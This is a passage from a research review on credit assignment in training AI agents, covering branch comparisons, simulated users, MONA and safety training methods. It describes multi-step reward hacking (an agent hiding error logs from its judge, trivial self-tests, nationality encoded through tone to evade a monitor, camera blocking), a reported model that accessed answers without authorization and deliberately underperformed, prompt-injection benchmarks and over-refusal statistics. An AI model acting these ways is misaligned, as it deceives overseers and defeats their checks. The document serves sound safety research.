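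The safety method COMPASS looks for the first risky state. It can catch dangers that happened to cause no harm, but someone has to decide what counts as risky, and the agent may learn to avoid risks that its task requires.

*HPFA* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) uses the second definition in the table, which resembles the decisive error in Who&When. After each replacement, the model redraws all later steps. Taken literally, this definition often places the error at the beginning of a run. In our example, any harmless change to step 1 is followed by success 77.5% of the time. A better test is whether the correction lowers the chance of harm compared with new continuations of the original action, and step 2 is the earliest step that passes. In practice, Zhu and colleagues compare a failed run with a successful one and search backward from the end for a difference whose repair works. This avoids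 many reruns, but the search can stop at a later step than their definition requires.

A failed run may have no step at which recovery becomes impossible. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) checked, at each point of failed runs in simulated airline and retail customer service, whether the correct remaining database changes could still produce the required result. Only 66 of 596 failed runs contained a step at which this became impossible. In the others, the agent could presumably still have completed the task when the run ended. Even among the 66, rules based on a step's position did no better than guessing at finding that step. Runs with irreversible harm should be more likely to contain such a step, since deleting records that have no backup rules out recovery at a definite point.

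A trainer who branches at both step 2 and step 5 doesn't have to choose between these targets, because each comparison assigns credit to the step where its branches split.

### The price of a reliable difference

Suppose that harm follows one reply with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, and that the continuations are independent. The number of pairs at which the expected difference equals 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, is

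$$n \approx 1.96^2\;\frac{p(1-p) + q(1-q)}{(p-q)^2}$$

With exactly this many pairs, the trainer would still miss the difference about half the time. Detecting it 80% of the time takes roughly twice as many pairs. The formula is only approximate when there are few pairs.

| Harm after live database / copy | Pairs for 1.96 standard errors | Pairs for 80% detection | Pairs in which both runs end alike |
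|---|---|---|---|
| 40% / 5% | 9 | 18 | 59% |
| 4% / 0.5% | 136 | 278 | 96% |
| 0.04% / 0.005% | 14,100 | 28,800 | over 99.9% |

In every row, opening the live database is eight times as likely to end in harm as making a copy, but showing this takes far more runs when harm is rare, because nearly all the evidence comes from the few continuations that end in harm. With 136 pairs at the rates in the middle row, the trainer can expect about five harmful runs after opening the live database and one or none after making a copy. Testing every step of a 50-step run this thoroughly would take as much compute as nearly 7,000 complete runs.

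Giving severe harm a much lower score doesn't reduce the number of pairs required. If harm lowers the score by 1,000 points instead of 1, the expected difference grows a thousandfold, but so does the noise, and one unlucky run can cause a huge update. The larger penalty does help distinguish harm from other variation in the score, such as how well the agent did its task.

The pairs can come from different prefixes. REFUEL, for example, averages over one pair from each of many conversations. This works for common choices, such as whether to copy a database, but some of the worst harms may arise in situations that are rare in the training data.

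If the trainer knows which later event is dangerous, forcing that event can save many runs. Suppose the agent deletes records without asking in 1% of runs. The trainer can force the deletion after both replies, measure how often it causes harm after each, and multiply the difference between the two harm rates by 1%. If one reply makes the deletion more likely, the trainer needs to multiply each harm rate by that reply's own deletion rate before subtracting. The estimate covers only harm caused by this deletion.

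### Returning an agent to the same situation

Comparing two branches assumes that both start from the same situation. For an agent, that situation includes files, running programs and sometimes the state of a random number generator.

In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) tested this assumption in an environment where tools fail at random. They saved 24 states, restored them, and let a fixed program continue in place of a model. The restored copies passed an identity check and, when started with the same random seed, agreed with one another in all 24 states. But they diverged from the original run in 9 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when tools failed 20% of the time. The environment drew the failures from a stream of random numbers, and the snapshots didn't record how much of that stream the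 run had used. When they also restored the position in the stream, every copy matched the original run.

The final grade didn't change in any of these tests, presumably because the program kept retrying failed calls. Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure whether such differences would change how a real model behaves.

For a trainer who needs only average outcomes, a different series of tool failures is just another random draw. Repeating the same random failures across pairs is a bigger problem, because a hundred pairs may then contain much less evidence than a hundred independent ones. When the researchers used the environment's single fixed seed, the 24 states produced only four distinct original runs. Each pair should therefore get its own random stream. Sharing that stream between the two branches of a pair can be useful, since both then meet the same failures as long as they make similar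 calls.

A restore can also fail without warning. In AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps, the software kept databases in memory and ignored the restored files until the researchers cleared it. If this happened in our example, the branch that makes a copy could start without the records the other branch had deleted, and the comparison would be worthless. Starting both branches from snapshots and checking that their starting states match guards against this.

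The time it takes to save and restore a state is much less of an obstacle than it was. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs, that saves only what has changed since the last checkpoint. In its programming tasks, a step changed on average about 0.005% of the file data and 12% of the program's memory. Saving a state takes 10.83 milliseconds and happens while the model is writing, and restoring one takes 1.86 milliseconds on average. Two existing sandboxes needed between 0.4 and 1.1 seconds for each operation. In a tree search over programming tasks, saving and restoring took 1–2% of the time, compared with 39–51% with the older methods.

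DeltaBox restores files and memory together, so that a program's memory doesn't refer to files that no longer exist. But like Shah's tool, it can't undo anything outside the sandbox. If the agent has changed a database on another server, sent an email or made a payment, the other system has to support undoing it, for instance by holding back changes until someone confirms them. These are often the actions that make a commitment harmful. Trainers therefore have to study them with imitation services, and the quality of the results depends on how closely those services match the real ones.

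### Do simulated users react like people?

Nobody can return a person to an earlier point in a conversation and make them forget what came after, so trainers usually continue the branches with simulated users. Let $b(h,m)$ be the error this introduces into the estimated Q-value of reply $m$. The comparison then measures

$$Q(h,m) - Q(h,m') + b(h,m) - b(h,m')$$

If the simulated user is too patient by the same amount after both replies, the errors cancel in the difference between branches, but not if it misrepresents how people react to one of the replies.

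Many simulations are still unrealistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people who played customers in 165 customer-service tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users, who volunteered more information and complained less. Results also depend on which model plays the user. In *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026), replacing only that model changed an agent's success rate on retail tasks from 67.0% to 75.9%.

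These errors may partly cancel out in a branch comparison, since both branches have the same task and simulated user. Two other studies are more relevant here because they gave a simulated user a real conversation up to some point and compared its next message with what the person actually wrote.

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses 1,777 conversations in which a chatbot had clearly challenged or endorsed the user's opinion. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. When GPT-6 Luna played the user, the rate was 27.1% in both cases. Luna reacted mainly to whether the chatbot was right, and it often disputed endorsements of the opinion it was supposed to hold. Two Claude models came close to the human difference between the two rates but pushed back far more often overall. A simulation can therefore get the overall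 rate wrong and the difference roughly right, or the reverse. The conversations didn't come from a randomized experiment, and a model labeled the reactions.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) analyzed 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers considered the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A branch comparison that used these simulated customers would make pressure look more effective than it is.

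On a scale from 0 to 4, the simulation overstated interest by 0.40 for customers who never bought and by 0.09 for those who did. Instructions saying that the customer could lose interest barely narrowed this gap, which Chen treats as the main flaw. Even a perfect simulation would show such a gap, because it would have no information about who will eventually buy and so would, on average, make future buyers too hesitant and the others too keen. But it would not overstate interest in both groups. The new instructions cut the average error to about a fifth of its original size, so better prompts may help more than Chen concludes.

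A simulated user can also have different traits in the two branches. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave simulated users an age and a sex and had them talk with an agent that either praised or criticized a book or film. They then asked the users about stable traits, such as race, citizenship and political party. With many models, the answers depended on which agent the user had talked to. A language model fills in missing details to fit the conversation, so a simulated manager might have a backup in the branch where our agent asks for permission, but not in the other.

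The remedy is to decide such facts before branching and give the simulation the same facts in both branches. In these experiments, adding details relevant to the topic usually reduced the drift, while adding general ones such as income and education sometimes increased it.

Training models specifically to imitate people looks promising. *OdysSim* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model on 21.4 million interactions, and it scored 93.2 for the realism of its reactions, compared with 93.5 for people. But this type of score reflects how often users express emotion, make accusations or change their approach across whole conversations, not whether they do so in response to the right replies. Agents trained with *MIMESIS* (2026), another purpose-built simulator, scored 29.5 on average with nine other simulated users, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user.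 The benefit carried over to other models, but this comparison included no people.

*SWE-WhatIf* (Kim, Wu and Kim, 2026) describes the test most like a branch comparison. It uses 89 recorded sessions of people working with coding agents. A person's old messages may not fit what a new agent does, so a simulator extracts what the person wanted, what they would accept and what prompted each request, then uses these to write new replies.

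Kim and colleagues ran each session with an agent that repeated the actions the real user had objected to and with one that avoided them. A model scored how much of the work each agent completed, with a penalty for needing more messages from the user. The agent that avoided the mistakes won 66.3% of the comparisons with the best simulator, but only 50.6% to 55.6% with three others, which chance could explain. In about half of its replays, even the best simulator asked for extra work that the real user had never requested.

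## Does rewarding early steps for later outcomes teach reward hacking?

Even when the difference between two branches' scores is perfectly reliable, the judge may have scored a run higher than it deserves. *Reward hacking* means earning a high score in a way that the designers wouldn't want if they understood it. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes single-step hacks from *multi-step reward hacking*, in which the high score requires at least two steps. A judge may see nothing wrong with any individual step. Trajectory-level feedback and branch comparisons both reward an early step for what it later brings about, so they can teach a plan that nobody would have approved.

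Researchers already knew that models can learn to manipulate the people who rate them. Farquhar and colleagues cite 2024 work by Williams and colleagues on targeted manipulation and deception in models optimized for user feedback, and by Wen and colleagues on models that learn from human feedback to mislead people. But manipulation alone is not evidence against rewarding early steps for later outcomes, because a single deceptive reply can win approval.

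### Two harmless habits that hide a loss

In the database example, suppose the judge learns about lost data only from an error log. At step 4 the agent can write this log to its usual place or to a temporary folder, and in 90% of runs it empties the temporary folder at the end. Writing the log to the temporary folder and emptying that folder are each harmless alone, but together they delete the judge's only evidence of lost data.

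An agent that works on the live database loses data in 40% of runs whether or not it moves the log, but if it moves the log, the judge notices a loss in only 4% of runs. In a branch comparison at step 4, moving the log therefore raises the judged score from 0.60 to 0.96. This gain of 0.36 is slightly larger than the 0.35 gain from making a copy at step 2. Collecting more pairs only makes the trainer more certain of these gains.

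An error in the judge's score, like an error in a simulated user, cancels out only if it is equally large in both branches. Training will favor any reply that makes the judge overrate its branch more than the other.

Hiding the log also weakens the incentive to be careful. If the agent always moves the log, the judge sees losses in 4% of runs on the live database and 0.5% of runs on a copy, so the trainer needs about 15 times as many pairs to tell the two apart.

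### Leaving foresight to the overseer

MONA, a training method from Google DeepMind, stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each step to maximize the rewards for that step and all later ones. MONA counts only the step's own reward and an overseer's approval:

$$\text{ordinary RL: } \max_m\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j \ge i} r_j \,\Big|\, h_i, m\Big] \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } \max_m\, \left[r^I(h_i,m) + r^A(h_i,m)\right]$$

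Here $r^I$ is the reward the step earns immediately, and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. The overseer can be a person or a model and may take as long as necessary to make the estimate, but must not look at what the step led to. In effect, MONA is turn-level feedback based on predicted outcomes rather than observed ones.

An agent trained this way can still carry out long plans. For example, it may learn to make a copy at step 2 because the overseer expects this to protect the data at step 5. But later rewards don't count toward its reward for step 2. Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary reinforcement learning gives the agent an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while MONA limits that incentive to the current state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A MONA agent can therefore still benefit from making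 a bad step look good to the overseer.

The table applies both objectives to the database agent, assuming that the judged score arrives as the reward for the last step.

| Choice | Effect in a branch comparison | Effect under MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Step 2: copy instead of live database | +0.35 | Whatever the overseer expects |
| Step 4, live database: move the log | +0.36 | Whatever the overseer expects, probably about 0 |
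| Last step, live database: empty the folder that contains the log | +0.40 | +0.40, plus or minus approval |

MONA removes the agent's reason to set up the trick, but the agent still has a reason to complete it if the setup is already in place. If the log is already in the temporary folder, emptying the folder is a single-step hack, and only the overseer's disapproval can discourage it.

### Easy tests, coded summaries and a blocked camera

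Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments designed to allow multi-step reward hacking. Both methods received the same rewards in the two environments that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the first, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a solution. A separate copy of Gemini rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem, and the solution earned reward by passing the model's own tests. After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, the test was a list that was already sorted, and the solution returned the list unchanged. The MONA model's solution sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned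 more reward, but the MONA models' solutions did better on high-quality tests that the models had not seen.

Ordinary reinforcement learning also included a rating for the test-writing step, but this didn't prevent the hack. Trivial tests were correct, so they got good ratings, and they made the next reward easier to earn. Step-level feedback protects against such plans only if the trainer doesn't also pass later rewards back to the step. In this experiment, the prompt told Gemini to be a bad programmer, because it already solved such problems well and would otherwise have had little to learn.

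The second environment used invented loan applications. The model summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could score at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

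MONA reached roughly this limit, and ordinary reinforcement learning exceeded it. A monitor that penalized references to nationality found almost none in either case. But changing only the nationality in an application sharply lowered the score under ordinary reinforcement learning, while MONA's stayed about the same. The model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning had learned to express nationality through tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favorably but warned about an "extremely low margin" when the same teacher was English.

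The monitor probably didn't cause this concealment. In one experiment, the team accidentally reversed the penalty, which rewarded the model for mentioning nationality, but the model still used tone instead. The experiment is good evidence that credit from a later decision can shape an earlier summary in ways a monitor misses, but weaker evidence that monitoring teaches models to hide things.

The third environment was a small grid in which an agent earned 1 point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The designers wanted only one box in the hole, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then push in both. This earned nearly 2 points, but about 0 under the designers' own scoring, which subtracted a point for the second box. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to block the camera, while the agent trained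 with MONA learned to push in one box. MONA also removed the blocking behavior when training started from a policy that always used it. The approval in this experiment came from a policy that already solved the task as intended, so the results show that good approval is enough but not that an overseer could provide it.

### The argument and its weak points

The case against long-range credit rests on four claims:

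1. Judges give some runs a higher score than they deserve.
2. Training finds runs of this kind that depend on an early step with no benefit of its own.
3. Long-range credit rewards this early step, because the final score is higher after it.
4. An overseer who can't see the outcome has no reason to prefer this step to its alternatives.

It is well established that judges overrate some runs. In *RLHS*, for instance, customers gave high ratings to advice that left them worse off. Long-range credit rewards the early step, which follows from the definition of a Q-value.

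It is less certain that training will find such plans. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which two agents could have taken turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried several ways of coordinating, including hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but ordinary reinforcement learning settled on the same honest bidding as MONA, which the researchers attribute to the training setup. In the loan task, ordinary reinforcement learning first found summaries that swayed even an untrained decision maker, and only later found a code that worked better when the same model wrote and read it. Plans that require coordination between steps may therefore take longer to learn than simple ones.

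The claim about the overseer is the most fragile, though it doesn't require the overseer to notice anything wrong. In the programming task, trivial tests got good ratings, but MONA still avoided them because nothing favored them over thorough tests. If the overseer likes the early step for some other reason, however, MONA will train the agent to take it. For example, if the overseer thinks logs belong in temporary folders, the agent will learn to put them there. Farquhar and colleagues accept that an agent can arrive at a hack by accident in this way, but consider this much less dangerous than training that searches for one. That seems right for elaborate plans, but the difference in danger may be small when two routine habits happen to combine badly.

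### When the judge reads the whole continuation

A branch comparison rewards outcomes because the early reply gets credit for what the agent did afterwards. Reading every word of both continuations only makes the score reflect those later actions more accurately. Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of producing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. The safest is for overseers to predict how they would finish the task themselves, and the next safest is to predict how useful the step will be to the agent. Letting the agent finish in a simulator and judging the consequences, as a branch comparison in a sandbox does, gives up most of MONA's benefits.

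Another experiment on the loan task came very close to a branch comparison. It replaced the overseer's approval with the result of a frozen model's decision based on each summary. Because the frozen model never changed, the policy writing the summaries couldn't coordinate with a later version of itself. The policy still learned to convey nationality through tone, since the frozen model responded to tone. Continuing branches with an older or fixed model therefore doesn't solve the problem.

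Reading the continuation can still help a great deal. Suppose the judge sometimes notices that the agent moved the log and then emptied the folder, and scores such runs 0. If the agent has opened the live database, moving the log no longer benefits it once the judge catches the completed trick more than 40% of the time. If the agent has opened a copy instead, where there is less to hide, 5% is enough. But training will then favor versions of the trick that the judge catches less often. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to antibiotic resistance, where a weak drug leaves the most resistant bacteria alive.

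This conflicts with the advice to show judges the consequences. *RLHS* used hindsight to stop a chatbot from making false promises, a single-step hack that MONA can't prevent. Farquhar and colleagues object that such feedback can bring back multi-step hacking, and prefer to fight single-step deception by other means. Which danger is greater depends on whether the agent can influence the evidence judges see. An agent with computer access can often edit its own log, whereas a chatbot has no way to change the resolution of a television that has already been sold.

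Having a judge rate the two replies before seeing how the conversations end guards against outcome bias and helps the trainer spot possible hacks. A reply that scores better only on outcomes may be a good idea the judge didn't foresee or the start of a hack, so it deserves a closer look before training.

### What newer studies add

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) is the follow-up that bears most directly on credit across steps. It reproduces the grid experiment and extends it to learned approval, to study how far approval can depend on outcomes before MONA's protection breaks down. This is the right question for branch comparisons, but an experiment on a small grid with a few boxes can't settle it for language-model agents.

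In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) partly defend trajectory-level feedback. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to question other models over many turns and uncover hidden behaviors. When each investigation was scored on its own, the auditor learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions it hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same target was more robust. The auditor then reached 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the larger Opus 4.6, although it also needed practice on harmless targets to keep false alarms rare. Both kinds of reward covered whole investigations, so the improvement came from better judgments rather than from assigning credit to shorter parts of an investigation.

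*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compared two related models on multi-step tasks using software tools. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, hacked far more often than DeepSeek-V3. This is evidence about the effect of reinforcement learning as a whole, and doesn't show what would have happened if credit had been limited to single steps.

*Reward-seeking* is a separate problem from reward hacking. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) describes reward hacking as doing something unintended that scores well, and reward-seeking as reasoning about what will score well and acting on it. A model that writes honest code only because it expects a grader to catch cheating is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

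Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues measured reward-seeking in copies of OpenAI's o3 by training them on invented documents about what their grader rewards (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The copies came from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. A late version broke an explicit promise of honesty in 87% of cases when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and in 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, found no such effect in the open model Olmo 3, so not every reinforcement-learning run seems to produce it.

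Neither experiment varied how far back credit for an outcome extends, and neither did the more theoretical work. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that a trait that isn't rewarded can spread because it tends to accompany something that is. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

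Reward-seeking limits the protection MONA can offer, because a model that has learned elsewhere to care about future scores may set up a hack even if MONA gives it no reason to. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos that looks like a multi-step plan. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score would have looked suspicious. We can't tell from this case whether long-range credit taught the model this behavior.

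### Good strategies that nobody foresees

MONA's drawback is that the agent can't learn to prefer a good step if the overseer doesn't see its value. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer can also misjudge a much more ordinary step. If it thinks that copying a database wastes time, MONA trains the database agent to open the live one, and the agent keeps losing data in 40% of those runs. More training won't correct this, but a branch comparison with a reliable check for lost data would probably reveal the mistake within 20 pairs.

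In theory, MONA finds an optimal policy if approval equals the value of the resulting position under the best possible policy. If approval equals the value under an expert's policy, MONA does at least as well as the expert, by the same argument that supports IterPO. MONA can also work when approval is somewhat inaccurate. In the grid, agents trained with noisy approval still solved the task without blocking the camera if training optimized over a suitable number of steps.

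The teaching experiment by Lang and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much performance a method like MONA loses in dialogue, because the turn-level method they tested resembled MONA and did clearly worse than whole-conversation training. But if the winning teacher had learned to exploit Gemini's preferences, that would have counted as success.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, and advised developers to improve monitoring first. They also described a compromise that counts real rewards for the next few steps and relies on approval after that. In the grid, looking further ahead generally improved performance but made hacking more common. Training could safely look further ahead when blocking the camera took more boxes.

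Branch comparisons could use the same compromise by stopping both continuations early. If the database agent's runs end right after step 5, the log still exists. The judge can then see the losses caused by opening the live database, so moving the log brings no advantage. This works only because the damage in our example appears before the agent destroys the evidence. The comparison would miss a loss that appeared weeks later, and the trainer usually doesn't know in advance how long a harm takes to appear or how many steps a hack needs.

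## Tests on harmful commitments by chatbots and agents

Four training studies measured harm directly. MOSAIC compares whole runs of an agent, COMPASS corrects the steps at which an agent's runs turned dangerous, and MTSA gives a chatbot's reply credit for how the dialogue ends. TRACE trains on single replies and then tests the chatbot in long dialogues. None compares all three schemes on the same harms with equal resources. The studies also use different models, tests and judges, so their harm rates are not comparable.

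In most of these tests, someone intends the harm. Either the user asks for something harmful, or an attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads (*prompt injection*). The tests much less often cover cases like the earlier example, in which the database agent does damage while working on a legitimate task for an honest client.

### MOSAIC: comparing whole runs

*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) tests MOSAIC, a Microsoft method for agents that use software tools, on three small open models. At each turn, the agent writes a plan and can then add a safety check, a short passage about possible harm, irreversible effects or changed permissions. It then calls a tool, gives its final answer, or calls a refusal tool that ends the run. No rule determines when the agent writes a safety check, so it has to learn this from the reward for the whole run.

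During training, the agent completes four runs of each task, and GPT-4o compares every pair. The reward for run $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_{j \ne i} P(i,j) + \text{format bonus} - \text{length penalty}$$

where $P(i,j)$ is 1 if run $i$ wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. A run can thus earn up to 3 points from the judge. GRPO then trains the agent on these rewards.

The argument for comparing runs in pairs is that judges can take into account when an agent refuses. Suppose two runs both end with a refusal, but one agent refuses at once while the other first follows an injected instruction and opens a confidential page. A judge who scores each run separately may approve of both, but one who sees them side by side can prefer the earlier refusal.

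To test this, Agarwal and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that rated one run at a time. The first three rows of the table come from AgentHarm, a set of 440 harmful tasks with harmless counterparts. The other rows come from Agent Security Bench, which tests prompt injection.

| Qwen2.5-7B | Untrained | Single scores | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm score on harmful tasks | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
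| Refuses harmful tasks | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Refuses harmless tasks | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Follows instructions injected into the user's message | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Follows instructions injected into tool results | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Completes harmless tasks | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

Pairwise training produced a safer agent on every measure of harm, but that agent also refused more harmless tasks and completed fewer of them. Both judges read complete runs, so the experiment does not test whether run-level feedback works better than turn-level feedback.

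The experiment also doesn't cleanly compare pairs with scores, because the judge of single runs could answer only "appropriate" or "inappropriate". When all four runs get the same answer, the judge gives GRPO no training signal, while pairwise comparisons can still rank them. Scoring each run from 0 to 10 might have narrowed the gap.

One of the paper's sample judgments may help explain the extra refusals. A user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy. The run that found and read a research file scored 2.5 points, the run that refused scored 2, and two runs that answered from general knowledge scored 1 and 0.5. Although GPT-4o had instructions that the agent should not refuse harmless tasks, the refusal scored above the average of 1.5, so this part of the reward made refusing more likely.

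Training had the opposite effect on Phi-4, which had refused 43% of harmless tasks. After training it refused 19%, and the share of harmless tasks it completed rose from 78% to 91%. But its harm score rose from 0.06 to 0.09, and its refusals of harmful tasks fell from 94% to 88%. It also followed 28% of the instructions injected in user messages, up from 19%, and 39% of those injected in tool results, up from 28%. Agarwal and colleagues call these regressions small, although the harm score and the success rate of attacks through user messages both rose by about half. The judge's instructions favor helping in borderline cases, which would push an overcautious model toward compliance.

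It is also hard to say how much the safety checks contributed. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B refused only 59% of harmful tasks after training, but it followed 24% of the instructions injected into tool results, compared with 33% with the checks, which contradicts the paper's summary. After full training, Qwen3-4B-Thinking wrote a safety check in only 0.1% of turns, yet its completion rate on harmless tasks rose from 44% to 85%, mainly because it stopped getting stuck in endless reasoning. GPT-4o, with no additional training, went from refusing no harmful tasks to refusing 92% once it had the safety check and the refusal tool, so part of MOSAIC's benefit evidently comes from giving an agent an explicit way to stop.

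AgentHarm's tasks are also harmful from the outset. In one, the user asks the agent to create a fake video of two politicians and post it as real, and the agent should refuse at the first turn. MOSAIC's results therefore show that pairwise judgments can help an agent recognize harmful requests and injected instructions, but not that the agent learns to avoid a harmful step that looks routine within a legitimate task.

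### COMPASS: correcting the first risky step

A model that would refuse a harmful question without search may, as a search agent, split it into harmless-sounding searches and assemble the results into a harmful answer. In *COMPASS*, Shen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 45.9% of harmful requests without search and 52.1% as a search agent. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 19.1% and 27.3%.

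COMPASS builds its training data in four steps:

1. For each harmful request, the agent explores a tree of possible runs, up to six steps deep. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, estimates the risk of each intermediate step and scores the harm in each final answer from 0 to 1. The final scores are backed up through the tree, so that each earlier position gets a risk score of its own.
2. In runs whose answer scores at least 0.7, the trainer picks the earliest position with a risk of at least 0.7, the step after it, and the final answer. In runs that ended harmlessly, the trainer picks the first step that DeepSeek rated at 0.7 or more.
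3. At each of these points, the original model receives a prompt to identify the risk and write a safe alternative of the same kind, such as a different search or a constructive refusal.
4. DPO trains the model on these pairs of safe and risky steps.

In one of the paper's examples, a user wants a statement that homeless people are lazy. The agent searches for common stereotypes about homelessness. The safe alternative is to search for the causes of homelessness.

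COMPASS trains on an early, an intermediate and a final step, so it doesn't have to identify a single step as the cause of harm. Its risk threshold of 0.7 can still miss a harmful commitment. In the database example, opening the live database at step 2 leads to harm in 40% of runs. The risk passes 0.7 only when the agent deletes the records at step 5, so COMPASS would label the deletion as the "first risky state". A threshold of 0.3 would catch step 2, but it would also flag many steps that usually end well.

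The method also doesn't fully compare the branches. The tree shows what followed the risky step, but the safe alternative ends after one step, and nobody checks what would happen next. For example, an agent could search for the causes of homelessness and still write the insulting statement.

The table compares COMPASS with other ways of training Qwen2.5-7B. The figures for harmful answers are averages over three sets of harmful requests, and those for correct answers are averages over three sets of ordinary questions. Safesearch, an earlier method, uses reinforcement learning with rewards for the final answer and for safe search queries.

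| Training | Harmful answers (%) | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1 | 28.4 |
| Safesearch | 20.0 | 33.1 |
| Imitating the safe alternatives | 12.7 | 25.5 |
| DPO on final answers only | 26.3 | 30.4 |
| COMPASS | 18.0 | 35.3 |

The most relevant comparison is with DPO on final answers. Adding earlier steps lowered the share of harmful answers by eight percentage points and also improved ordinary answers. This is some of the best evidence in these studies that training on early steps reduces harm. But some of the gain may come from more varied training pairs, since COMPASS can take three pairs from each harmful run.

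COMPASS agents also searched less, averaging 2.6 to 3.5 steps per request, depending on the test set, compared with 3.8 to 4.3 for agents trained only on final answers. On the hardest set, among the runs that did search, training on final answers produced slightly fewer harmful answers than COMPASS. This suggests that COMPASS works partly by making the agent stop sooner, not only by making its searches safer, although the requests that still led to a search may have differed between the two agents.

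Simply imitating the safe alternatives led to even fewer harmful answers than COMPASS, although Shen and colleagues write that COMPASS consistently outperformed this variant. However, the imitating agent was much less useful, and its rate of correct answers was ten points lower. The better method therefore depends on how much usefulness a developer would give up for safety.

Finding the right steps also mattered. Replacing the guided tree with random runs, while keeping the rest of the method, raised the share of harmful answers to 28.1%. With a standard tree search, which estimates risk by completing runs instead of querying a model, the share was 21.3%, and producing the data took about 50% more computing time.

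These rates depend heavily on the judge. GPT-4o-mini rated 18.0% of COMPASS's answers harmful, compared with 24.9% for Qwen3-Max and 27.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, though COMPASS still had the lowest rate under the other two judges. People checked only the risk estimates. Five AI safety researchers rated 48 intermediate steps, and their consensus on whether a step was above the threshold matched DeepSeek's estimates in 85% of cases.

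### MTSA: scoring the end of the dialogue

A user can also lead a chatbot to a harmful answer gradually, by hiding the purpose of a request across several messages. In *MTSA*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots against a model that imitates such a user for up to five turns. They alternated between training the attacker and the chatbot for three rounds, so the chatbot faced increasingly capable attacks.

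MTSA trains the chatbot by applying REFUEL's loss to pairs of dialogues that continue from the same prefix, so it tests branch comparisons as a way to reduce harm. The reward model ArmoRM scores the finished dialogues for safety and helpfulness.

Guo and colleagues made two changes to how the pairs are produced. In the first round, the chatbot rarely produces safe replies by itself, so they use a safety prompt to help rewrite its harmful replies, and they continue the dialogue from the rewritten reply. This helps because a model can't learn from alternatives it never tries.

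The second change is less helpful. The trainer samples several dialogues and keeps those with the highest and lowest scores, so the difference in scores is no longer an unbiased estimate of the difference in Q-values. In the database example, the average difference between making a copy and opening the live database is 0.35. If the trainer kept only pairs in which one run ended in harm and the other didn't, the average would be about 0.85. Training would still favor the copy, but it would overstate its advantage.

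The table shows results for Zephyr-7B. MART is an earlier method that also alternates between training an attacker and training a chatbot, but on single exchanges. GPT-4o helped judge the harm.

| Zephyr-7B | Untrained | MART | MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks by MTSA's attacker (%) | 74.5 | 48.5 | 23.5 |
| Harmful replies in CoSafe dialogues (%) | 41.2 | 26.8 | 18.8 |
| Harmful replies to single BeaverTails prompts (%) | 24.5 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
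| General ability (MT-Bench) | 6.76 | 6.46 | 6.78 |

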